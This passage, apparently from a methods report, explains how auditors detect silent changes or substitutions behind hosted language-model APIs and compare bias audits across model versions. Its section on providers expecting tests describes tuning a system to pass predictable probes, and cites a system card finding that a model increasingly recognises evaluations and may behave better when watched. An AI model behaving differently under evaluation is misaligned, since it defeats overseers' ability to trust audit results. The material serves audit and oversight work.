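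Parikh keeps scoring simple where possible. If a question allows only a fixed set of replies, a short program checks for an exact match, so scoring doesn't depend on a model that could change over time. For coding agents, the test environment records what the agent did, and a program compares this with what the agent reported. Language models score only open-ended answers. A person first writes the scoring categories after reading a sample, models from several companies apply them, and a person then scores a separate sample without seeing the models' results. For the main findings of one study, agreement between the models and the person was 0.80 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect, except on whether a model cited its own nature or rules. Agreement there was 0.54, so results that depend on that category are less reliable.

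That study put models under social pressure, for example by having a user insist that 5 × 9 = 54. The oldest third of the 38 models gave in 43 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for models released since mid-2025. However, Parikh tested the older models as companies serve them now, and they may have behaved differently at launch. The frozen questions are also public, and Parikh acknowledges that a lasting record needs fresh ones alongside them.

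*ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 position paper, proposes that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, require a small drift-audit file with any paper whose main claims rely on a hosted model. The file would contain a few probes whose results ought to stay the same, such as whether the model still refuses a certain request or returns data in the required format. It would also include a machine-readable record of where the original results came from and a script for rerunning the probes.

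A reader who ran the script a year later could check with only a handful of probes whether the service still behaved as it had during the study. But so few probes can easily miss a change in the behaviour that the paper measured, so an auditor should choose some of them from the audit's own borderline questions.

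## Checking whether the same name still returns the same system

The system behind a model name may change after the first audit round, even if the auditor keeps the questions and scorer fixed. The quickest check is to read any identifying information the provider sends with each answer. Statistical tests compare the answers themselves, so they don't depend on the provider's labels. Only signed proof from the provider's own hardware could establish which configuration produced an answer.

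### The codes that OpenAI returns

OpenAI's system fingerprint is the most detailed identifier available from a provider. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints in a survey that ran from 11 March to 10 May 2026. They kept the settings and internet address the same, so the variation in the fingerprints had to come from OpenAI's side.

| Model name | Share of answers with the commonest code | Distinct codes |
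|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 18.8% | 37 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 14.8% | 77 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 10.2% | 129 |
| GPT-4o, alias | 10.4% | 137 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 version | 8.4% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1, alias | 7.2% | 223 |

If two answers are picked at random from the two months, the chance that their codes match is no higher than the share of answers with the most common code. For the dated version of GPT-4.1, that share is 8.4 per cent, so the codes would differ more than nine times in ten. An auditor who treated each new code as a new system would have to discard almost every comparison. The code therefore can't serve as a stable reference, which must point to the same configuration for as long as people rely on the audit.

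This doesn't show that the model's behaviour changed. The survey covered the codes, not the content of the answers, and two groups of machines running identical weights might well return different codes.

The codes can still help show which version an alias leads to. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 version, or 94 per cent of that version's codes, and none with the May or November versions. This matches OpenAI's documentation, which said the alias led to the August version. If the overlap disappeared between two rounds, the auditor would have good reason to suspect OpenAI had redirected the alias. But OpenAI has deprecated the field containing the codes and left it out of its newer Responses API, so it is poorly suited to a study lasting several years.

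### Comparing token probabilities

Some APIs return the model's probabilities for the likeliest next tokens along with the token it produced. They give these as logarithms, known as log probabilities. A single token reveals only which option the software picked, but the probabilities also show how close the alternatives came, so even a slight change in the model can be visible. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a very cheap test:

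1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities. Repeat this, for example, ten times.
2. Do the same on a later date.
3. For each token that appears, calculate its average log probability on each date and the size of the difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
4. Pool the 20 responses, split them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculate S. Repeat this many times.

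In symbols,

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i on the two dates and n is the number of tokens. The random splits, which make this a permutation test, show how large S tends to be when the dates make no difference. If only 10 of 1,000 random splits give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01. An auditor who works at the 5 per cent level raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05.

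The researchers tried the test on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, here one update of the weights after training on one extra conversation. Checking GPT-4.1 every hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the cheaper of two earlier methods. All the methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that altered the weights much less.

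Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They set a high threshold for reporting a change, partly because some endpoints fluctuate much more than others. The difference between one set of 24 hourly responses and the next had to be at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. They still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public.

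When the researchers asked about some of the earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers could not confirm what had changed, but a shift this large is very unlikely to be ordinary noise.

The 37 cases amount to 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrived at random at that rate, an endpoint would have a 58 per cent chance of changing at least once between two audit rounds a year apart. The rate varied widely by provider. Fireworks averaged 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. However, OpenAI's endpoints were monitored for a combined total of only 6.9 years, so a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year is still plausible.

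The researchers followed one of the unchanged OpenAI endpoints, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, from June to December 2025. Ristea and Mavroudis later collected 129 different codes for the same name in two months. The periods don't overlap, but the results suggest that OpenAI's codes change far more often than the model's behaviour does.

The main obstacle is access to log probabilities, which only 23 per cent of reachable endpoints returned when the researchers checked OpenRouter. A provider can also unintentionally make the test more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began rejecting OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 output tokens, although OpenAI's own API still accepted them.

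The test can also miss changes that matter to an auditor. A new filter that blocks questions about weapons probably wouldn't be triggered by the letter "x", and an update that only makes answers shorter might not change the first token. When the test does detect a change, the result doesn't distinguish new weights from new hardware.

### Inputs where two answers are tied

Most APIs return only text, so the same group developed a second method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). At temperature zero, a model nearly always begins its answer to a given input with the same token. But for some inputs, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely, and tiny numerical differences determine which one the model outputs. A very small change to the model can break the tie,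 after which only one of the two tokens appears.

The auditor finds border inputs by sending many very short texts three times each and keeping those whose first output token varies. The auditor then samples each one repeatedly to establish a baseline and later checks whether the same tokens still appear.

Suppose two tokens are equally likely and the auditor collects ten answers in each round. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if a token appears in one round but not the other. When nothing has changed, a false alarm requires one of the rounds to produce the same token ten times in a row, which happens at most 0.4 per cent of the time. If the model has changed and now always produces one token, the auditor misses the change only if the first round contained only that token, which has a chance of about one in 1,000.

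The researchers used up to five border inputs per endpoint and collected 50 baseline answers and three new answers for each input. In laboratory tests, B3IT scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost, about $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

They then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days, collecting three answers per input. When two tokens are equally likely, all three answers match a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed, so a single day's result is unreliable. They therefore counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then stayed far from it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this test, which works out to about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the first study, but the two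 studies covered different services.

A public record explains one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The company had announced this in its changelog, but, as Chauvin points out, a program using the old name would have kept running. Two other changes affected a DeepSeek model on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Those hosts may have made a similar swap, because Together AI had redirected the same DeepSeek model six days before the Mistral one.

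B3IT works on more services than the first method, but not all. The researchers found at least one border input on 78 per cent of 131 endpoints. They could not test two reasoning models on Amazon Bedrock because the service hides the reasoning, including the first token. The method also needs a temperature at or near zero. Google and Anthropic are withdrawing that setting, so auditors can't count on running B3IT as designed on either company's newest models.

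### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from a reference and one from the service under test. The reference can be a model's published weights or the same API at an earlier date, so an auditor who stored the answers from the first round already has most of what the test needs.

Their preferred version measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It then calculates

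distance = (average similarity within the old answers) + (average similarity within the new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

In an invented example, two old answers to the same prompt match at 40 positions on average, two new ones also match at 40, but an old and a new one match at only 34. The distance is 40 + 40 − 2 × 34 = 12. If the system had not changed, all three averages would be about the same and the distance close to zero. A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain a distance of 12.

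With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77 per cent against alterations such as compressing the weights or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. From a model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, it could also usually detect that the model had been fine-tuned on computer code. This is encouraging for auditors because an update aimed at one skill can detectably change a model's output on other tasks.

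In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta published. Some differed from the published model as much as a completely different model would. Each test cost less than a dollar.

This test needs only text. Because it can use the audit's own questions, it is better suited to detecting a new filter than a one-letter prompt is. It mainly requires a good baseline from the old system. It also reacts to any difference in wording, even one that doesn't matter to the audit.

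### Testing every day without constant false alarms

A test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. An auditor who runs one every day can expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05), and will more likely than not get the first within two weeks. Dividing the 5 per cent by 365 would make false alarms rare, but the stricter tests would miss many real changes.

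Statisticians have studied this problem for decades as change-point detection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to AI and describes the aim as detecting a real change as quickly as possible while controlling false alarms.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a sequential test for auditors, based on imaginary bets. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1. For each new prompt, a scorer rates the old system's answer and the new system's answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The wealth then changes as follows:

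new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(old system's score) − φ(new system's score)) / e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network that uses earlier prompts to learn which scores are more typical of the old system. The tolerance, ε, is the amount of change the auditor will ignore. If the systems differ by no more than ε, no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The wealth then has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the auditor checks or when the test stops. If the systems differ by more, the network learns to exploit the difference and the wealth grows. If it grows by 35 per cent per batch of prompts, it passes 20 after ten batches, and the auditor declares a change.

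Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open-weight models and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 answers, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80 per cent of the time, and larger changes took fewer answers to detect. When they compared each original with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent.

They also showed how an auditor can choose the tolerance, ε. They measured how far Llama 3's toxicity scores moved when they changed only the sampling settings, and used that distance as ε. The test still detected all five versions that they had trained further on tasks unrelated to toxicity. One of these, trained partly to describe code and detect stereotypes, became more toxic than a version that someone else had deliberately trained to refuse less. An update that a provider honestly describes as unrelated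 to safety could therefore still change the result of a safety audit.

Each comparison in the test uses a different prompt, so an auditor with 1,000 stored answers from a retired system can make at most 1,000 comparisons. The test also needs a reliable scorer, and the researchers used the Perspective API, which is about to close. It can easily miss a change that appears only in rare circumstances, such as a backdoor that a secret phrase activates.

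Sequential methods are already in use on live services. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours, compares the answers with a baseline and adds up the evidence over time. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and compressed weights at the first check after the change. A slight reduction in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect.

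Stability also depended heavily on the host. In November 2025, Kimi K2 was completely stable on the service of its developer, Moonshot, but nearly every check of the same model on DeepInfra triggered the monitor's alarm. An auditor using DeepInfra would have had to learn its normal variation before interpreting any difference between rounds.

### Changes that matter to the audit

An alarm shows only that something has changed. In December 2025, the same monitor flagged a change at another host, Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware provider after a machine failed. A change of hardware gives little reason to expect a model to refuse fewer requests or treat job applicants differently.

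Gao and colleagues found that, on a programming test, the distance between two services' answers explained about 39 per cent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. A large distance therefore makes a relevant change more likely, but some services gave very different answers and scored almost the same.

The most efficient approach is to run a cheap check continuously and ask the audit's own questions as soon as it raises an alarm. The combination is more informative than either alone:

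| Cheap check | Audit's own questions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No clear difference | Any relevant change is too small to see |
| Alarm | No clear difference | A change that has little effect on this behaviour |
| No alarm | Clear difference | A filter or other layer that the cheap check doesn't reach, or a fault in the scoring |
| Alarm | Clear difference | A change that affects the audited behaviour, from a cause still to be found |

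The change described in the third row is a particular risk in safety audits, because providers often respond to a problem by adjusting a filter. To detect it, the auditor should add some borderline questions from the audit to the regular checks at least once a week. These cost more than one-letter prompts, but a shift in an audited behaviour, like the one in GPT-4.1's pattern of bias, may not show up in the other checks.

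Finding no clear difference between rounds also doesn't show that there is none. Suppose the refusal rate is 50 per cent in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, with 385 independent answers in each. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 8. If a change of 5 points would matter to the regulator, the auditor can't rule it out with these results. The auditor should decide before the first round how large a change would matter, and collect enough answers to rule out a change of that size.

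### Checking that a host serves the right model

When an auditor tests an open-weight model through a hosting company, or any model through a broker, the service may also have been running a different model from the start, or may send some requests to a cheaper one.

Partial substitution is harder to detect than full substitution. If a host sends 10 per cent of requests to another model, only about 20 of 200 answers will come from that model, and they will barely affect the average. Honest hosts also differ because they choose their own temperatures, system prompts and other settings. A test sensitive enough to detect the 20 answers may therefore wrongly flag honest hosts.

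*API-TAIL* (2026) separates the two by looking for individual answers that the genuine model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs that model privately and measures how surprising each of the host's answers would be if the model had written it. An unusual setting makes all the answers a little more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still extremely surprising and raises an alarm if there are more than the genuine model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

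*API-TAIL*'s false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent on 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest. With 200 requests and 10 per cent substitution, it detected at least 69 per cent of cases in 13 of 16 settings. Two earlier tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, detected none in the settings where the researchers compared them under the same rules. But *API-TAIL* detected nothing, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from the developer's platform with ordinary settings. This gap matters for repeat audits because an older release is one of the likeliest substitutes.

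*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies a model by the answers it gives most often when asked for a number between 1 and 100, a colour or an animal. This works because language models are bad at choosing at random, and each favours different answers. Bruckner put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models, for a total of about $34. With the full set, the test wrongly rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3 per cent of impostors. An auditor who checked 100 honest endpoints would therefore wrongly fail about seven of them, so a failed test calls for further investigation before any accusation.

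Where two providers offered the same model, 10 of 34 pairs differed more than a genuine match should. Bruckner ignores refusals so that a new safety filter won't disturb the identification. That makes sense for identifying a model, but an auditor could get a perfect match from a service whose safety behaviour had changed completely.

*KBF* (2026) checks for substituted models by asking questions at the edge of what a model knows. It caught all 155 substitutions tested and wrongly rejected none of 16 genuine endpoints. With so few genuine endpoints, the true rate of wrongful rejections could still be as high as 17 per cent.

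All three methods need a trusted copy of the model for comparison. An auditor can download an open-weight model, or compare a broker's version of a closed model with the developer's own API. But nobody outside OpenAI has a separate copy of GPT-6 Astra, so an auditor checking OpenAI's API can only compare its current answers with its past ones.

### When the provider expects the test

A provider has a reason to interfere with the test if its approval depends on the system staying the same. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how such a provider could change the system, then tune the new version to give the old answers to the questions it expects from auditors. They present this as a threat, not as something they observed.

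Asking more questions of the same kind can't prove that the system is unchanged. An auditor can ask only a tiny fraction of what users might ask, and a different system could match the old one on every question the auditor asks. A provider that can predict the questions can ensure that it does. Matching answers then show only that the system behaves the same way on those questions. Probing is therefore good at revealing accidental and routine changes, but it can't rule out a change that a provider is determined to hide.

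An auditor can make such tuning harder by making the tests less predictable. Bruckner suggests drawing everyday questions from a large pool and rewording them for each test. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend keeping some probes private and changing them over time.

They also recommend making some requests look like ordinary traffic from a range of accounts and places. Regulators and consumer groups have long used mystery shoppers in the same way. If the provider can't tell which accounts belong to the audit, it can pass only if the system behaves well for every similar account, which is what the audit was meant to ensure. The auditor should get the provider or the regulator to agree to such checks in advance, since the standard terms may not allow them.

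Unannounced requests can't rule out a system that changes its behaviour based on what a request contains rather than which account sent it. The model may do this without anyone at the company intending it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reported that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was in an evaluation. If a newer model recognises tests more often and behaves better when it does, its audit results can improve without any benefit to users.

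An auditor can look for signs that a model recognises the test by writing some questions in two versions, one like an exam and one like a real user's message. Suppose refusals rise from 60 to 80 per cent on the exam version but only from 60 to 65 per cent on the realistic one. The realistic questions are then the better guide to what users get, and part of the apparent improvement may come from the model recognising the test. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two versions also differ in style and a model may recognise the realistic one as a test too.

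### Signed proof from the hardware

A provider could use a method called attestation to show whether the same name still returns the same system. It would run the model in a secure enclave, like the one Trask and colleagues used for private test questions. When the enclave starts, it records which weights and settings it has loaded. It then signs each answer with a secret key, and the hardware issues a report that ties the key to that record.

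The auditor would save the report from the first round and compare it with the one from the second. If they matched and the signatures were valid, the same configuration had produced both sets of answers. The provider could no longer pass the check by tuning a new system to imitate the old one, because the report depends on what the enclave is running, not on the model's answers.

The proof covers only what is inside the enclave. Auditors can't tell from the signature whether the provider filters questions before they enter the enclave or edits answers after they leave. A valid signature on the auditor's answers also doesn't show that other customers reach the same system, unless they can check signatures too. It doesn't show that the system is safe, either.

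Routine maintenance would also cause difficulty because, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, any change to the configuration produces a different report. A single report covering everything could change as often as OpenAI's fingerprint codes do, and the changes could be just as uninformative. Separate records for the weights, system prompt, filters and serving software would be far more useful, because an auditor could then see, for example, that the weights were identical but the filter was new.

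Attestation requires the provider to cooperate, set up the enclave honestly and have no control over the system that issues the reports. It also requires suitable hardware, considerable engineering work and a way of managing the keys, which Ristea and Mavroudis say does not yet exist for AI services at commercial scale. They consider attestation worth the expense for regulatory decisions, where a provider may have a reason to hide a change, and recommend behavioural tests for everyday research.

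Mathematical proofs could in principle replace trust in hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can show, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular answer. But Chauvin and colleagues note that one such system takes several minutes to prove a single result from a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At five minutes per proof, a round of 1,155 answers would take about four days of computing.

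## Comparing rounds when a version has been changed or retired

Once an auditor knows that a system has changed, they have to work out how much of the difference in results between rounds comes from the new version and how much from other causes. This is much easier while the old version can still be queried, as an early dispute about GPT-4 showed.

### The dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. From March to June, GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 to 76. GPT-4 also stopped following an instruction to think step by step, and its average answer to these questions shrank from 638 characters to four. It answered fewer sensitive questions too, which is the kind of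 change safety auditors look for.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in a model's behaviour does not mean it has lost capability. They were responding to many readers' conclusion that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse. A model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat. Companies regularly adjust its behaviour with cheaper fine-tuning, which can bring out or suppress an ability.

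The first version of the study used only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither version could tell prime numbers from composite ones and that only the usual guess had changed.

A later version of the study includes 500 composites and still reports the fall from 84 to 51 per cent. The results may disagree because the two groups chose different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and more than half of the composites in their range are even, which a model can tell from the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30. The March version may have recognised easy composites without being able to test hard ones. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse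 over Time*, Zou, a co-author of the study, said it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

An auditor usually cares about behaviour, since a hidden ability doesn't help a user who gets a wrong answer. In that case, the report should say that the system answers differently, not that it has lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor could test their explanation because OpenAI still offered the March snapshot. If OpenAI had already retired it, they could have pointed out the missing composite numbers, but they couldn't have shown how leaving them out affected the results.

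### The same audit a year later

Facchini ran a similar comparison over 13 months, with 248,400 calls. In each call, a language model played a venture capitalist who read a short start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The names suggested a gender and one of six origins. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged each of the 216 resulting profiles 25 times.

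Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026, all on a pitch for a language-learning tool. In October 2026, six models judged that pitch again, along with five new pitches. By the second round, only GPT-4.1 of the original four still answered under its old name. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used.

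Facchini compared nine effects in GPT-4.1 between the two Septembers, including the advantages of an elite university, a woman's name and a French name. Together, the nine effects changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single effect did after a correction for making nine comparisons. Because a striking result is more likely to occur by chance when there are more comparisons, the correction requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.0056 instead of 0.05. The advantage for French names fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero, but the p-value for that change was 0.015. The results therefore support the claim that GPT-4.1's pattern of bias changed, but not a firm claim about any one group.

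The advantage of elite founders fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. The British and Chinese gaps barely changed, and almost all of the fall came from the American universities, where Harvard's lead over Utah shrank from about €29,300 to €17,600.

The October repeat helps show how much GPT-4.1 varies over a shorter period. Its elite advantage was 0.38 standard deviations, almost the same as five weeks earlier. For this effect and three others, the change over the year was at least four times the change over five weeks. For women and for founders with Latin American or Kurdish names, the change over the year was less than twice the five-week change, so ordinary variation could account for it.

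The first-round record is incomplete because Facchini's software didn't save the model name that each service returned in 2025. Billing records support the identity of the other three models, but OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough, so GPT-4.1 can only be identified from the code that sent the requests. That code also saved every prompt, and the 2025 and 2026 files match byte for byte, so the questions didn't change. Facchini still can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it served GPT-4.1 or replaced the model behind the name. A saved model name would have confirmed which name OpenAI returned, but it wouldn't have settled this question, because the provider writes the name.

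### What the successors had in common

Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs on the original pitch, but their advantage ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. The gap in euros also changed when one model replaced another:

| Provider | Average gap, old model | Average gap, successor | Time between the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | Same day |
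| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | One year |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | One year |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | One year |

These averages count a refusal to invest as zero, which hides a change in how the DeepSeek models favoured elite founders. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, among the founders it funded, gave elite ones about €30,400 more. The newer model funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only €9,400 more. A rule based only on the amounts given to funded founders would have recorded a large improvement.

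Mistral's result depends on the unit. The gap fell slightly in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, from 0.23 to 0.51, because the new model's amounts varied much less. An auditor should therefore choose the outcome and the unit before the first round, and store the data needed to calculate other outcomes and units.

The bias extended beyond language-learning start-ups. Elite founders had an advantage in 35 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and 33 of the results remained significant after correction. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's successor model. But the size of the advantage depended heavily on the pitch, and Mistral's largest advantage was 2.7 times its smallest.

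A model's results can also change considerably within a few weeks. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 gave elite founders about €36,700 more than others. In October, under the same name and with the same settings, the gap was €34,400 larger, and the increase remained significant after correction. GPT-4.1 and the DeepSeek and Mistral successors showed no clear change over the same five weeks. Facchini repeated each run only once, so the increase for Claude could be a lasting change, or its results could always vary this much.

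### Evidence that expires before the bias does

Facchini explains the results with a theory called evidence anchoring. According to this theory, how long an audit stays useful depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. A class of models may share a flaw because developers trained them on similar data. An investment fund controls changes if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, but OpenAI controls them if the fund rents GPT-4.1.

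For rented models, the theory predicts that a bias shared by the whole class will persist through each replacement, but evidence about any one model will no longer apply once that model is replaced. Neither the fund nor its regulator can tell from the answers when a model has been replaced, so the fund may be defending a system it doesn't control with figures for a model that no longer exists. Facchini suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a class, or giving the fund more control through stable versions and a reliable record of which model answered.

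The results fit this theory, but they don't test it independently because Facchini developed it after seeing the first two rounds. Only the prediction that the bias would appear across different pitches came before the data for that study. The theory is more useful to a regulator who needs to know the direction of a bias than to one who has set a maximum size for it.

Other behaviours may not persist like this. Education is not a protected characteristic, so providers may have had little reason to train the preference away. But they deliberately adjust refusals, and in the McGill audit a new Gemini model was harder to misuse than the earlier one for one kind of harm and easier for another. An auditor needs results from several successive models before assuming that a behaviour belongs to the class.

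### Splitting the change between rounds

An overlap run lets the auditor divide the total change between rounds into two parts. Call the old version's result in the first round O₁, its result at the later date O₂, and the new version's result at the later date N₂. Adding and subtracting O₂ gives

N₂ − O₁ = (N₂ − O₂) + (O₂ − O₁)

The part N₂ − O₂ is the difference between the versions on the same day. The part O₂ − O₁ is the change under the old version's unchanged name. It includes the effects of any serving change, undisclosed replacement or change in the auditor's own tools.

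OpenAI's models are the only pair that Facchini could test on the same day. The gap between elite and other founders was:

| Model and date | Average gap |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, September 2025 (O₁) | €16,950 |
| GPT-4.1, September 2026 (O₂) | €12,966 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, September 2026 (N₂) | €24,987 |

The total change is 24,987 − 16,950 = +€8,037. The difference between the versions is 24,987 − 12,966 = +€12,021, and the change under the old name is 12,966 − 16,950 = −€3,984. An auditor with only the first and last figures would have reported that the gap grew by about €8,000 and missed that the new model's gap was about €12,000 larger than the old model's on the same day.

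Both parts are uncertain. The difference between the versions has a p-value of 0.024, or 0.60 after correction for the 36 comparisons across all four pairs. The change under the old name has a p-value of 0.084, or 0.585 after correction for nine. The errors are also linked, because both parts use O₂. If chance made O₂ €2,000 too low, the difference between the versions would be €2,000 too high and the change under the old name €2,000 too low, but the total would not change. Extra answers from the old version at the later date therefore improve both estimates.

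The October repeat shows how risky it is to rely on a single day's results. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was €12,964 smaller than in September, and GPT-4.1's was €693 larger. Applying these changes to the September figures gives gaps of €12,023 for GPT-5.6 Sol and €13,659 for GPT-4.1. The difference between the versions is then −€1,636 instead of +€12,021, and the total change since 2025 is −€4,927 instead of +€8,037. An auditor who had run the overlap in October would have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly less biased than GPT-4.1.

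Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's drop came from Harvard's lead over Utah falling from about €32,300 to slightly below zero. The overall drop is also uncertain, with a p-value of 0.062 before correction. An auditor should therefore spread an overlap run over several weeks if the provider gives enough notice.

The same split can help locate a law's effect if the auditor also tests a comparison behaviour. In this invented example, a law requires chatbots to refuse one kind of request:

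| Refusal rate | Old version, before the law | Old version, after it | New version, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated request | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Similar unregulated request | 58% | 63% | 73% |

Under the old name, refusals rose by 5 points for both kinds of request, which leaves nothing to attribute to the law. Between the versions, refusals differ by 20 points for the regulated request and 10 for the other. If the two kinds of request would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the estimated effect of 10 points comes entirely from the new version.

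In a consumer app, the auditor also has to check that the old version is the one answering. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that in September 2025, users who had selected GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticed a different, safety-focused model answering emotional or sensitive messages. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT called this a safety measure. An auditor who asked about self-harm in an overlap run that month could have measured the wrong model, although the answers would still have accurately recorded what users received.

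Universities and companies may get a slightly longer overlap in the app. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that administrators can switch on older models that remain available during a transition. But when OpenAI retired several models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, Enterprise workspaces kept GPT-5 models only until 19 February, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

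### What is lost when the old version is gone

If the old version is no longer available, the auditor can't measure O₂, only the total change. In the OpenAI example, the total of +€8,037 could come entirely from a larger gap in the new model, with no change under the old name, or from any other combination of the two changes that adds up to the same amount.

Facchini had this problem with Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, and describes those comparisons as "successor plus one year". Google's gap fell by €11,090. An auditor could try to use a model that was still available to estimate how much the earlier model's gap would have changed over the year. If Gemini 2.0 Flash's gap had changed by as much as GPT-4.1's did, in either direction, the difference between the Gemini versions would lie between −€7,106 and −€15,074.

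This calculation shows how sensitive the result is to the missing measurement, but it can't replace that measurement. Claude's gap moved by €34,400 in five weeks. If the old Gemini model's gap had fallen by that much before Google retired the model, the new model would have favoured elite founders more than the old one did by then, the opposite of what the total suggests.

Auditors can preserve some comparability by testing the old and new versions together at every replacement, even between the main rounds. Suppose model B refuses 8 percentage points more often than model A when B replaces it, and model C later refuses 3 points less often than B. The auditor can estimate that C refuses 5 points more often than A, although nobody tested A and C on the same date. This assumes that the difference between A and B would have stayed the same after A's retirement. Each added comparison also increases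 the error. If each comparison has a standard deviation of 3 points, a chain of four independent comparisons has a standard deviation of 6.

### Research exceptions and preserved models

An archived version, a retired model that researchers can run again, could supply the missing measurement. Researchers needed one in March 2023, when OpenAI shut down Codex, a model for writing computer code. Blankvoort reports in *The benefits of open-source AI* that nearly a hundred papers had used Codex, but OpenAI gave only three days' notice (Willison, 2023, *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*).

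After widespread criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would continue to support Codex for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. This helped, but it gave researchers little basis for planning. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reports that they had to apply through a form, that OpenAI decided who qualified, and that access lasted "for a limited period of time" that the company didn't specify.

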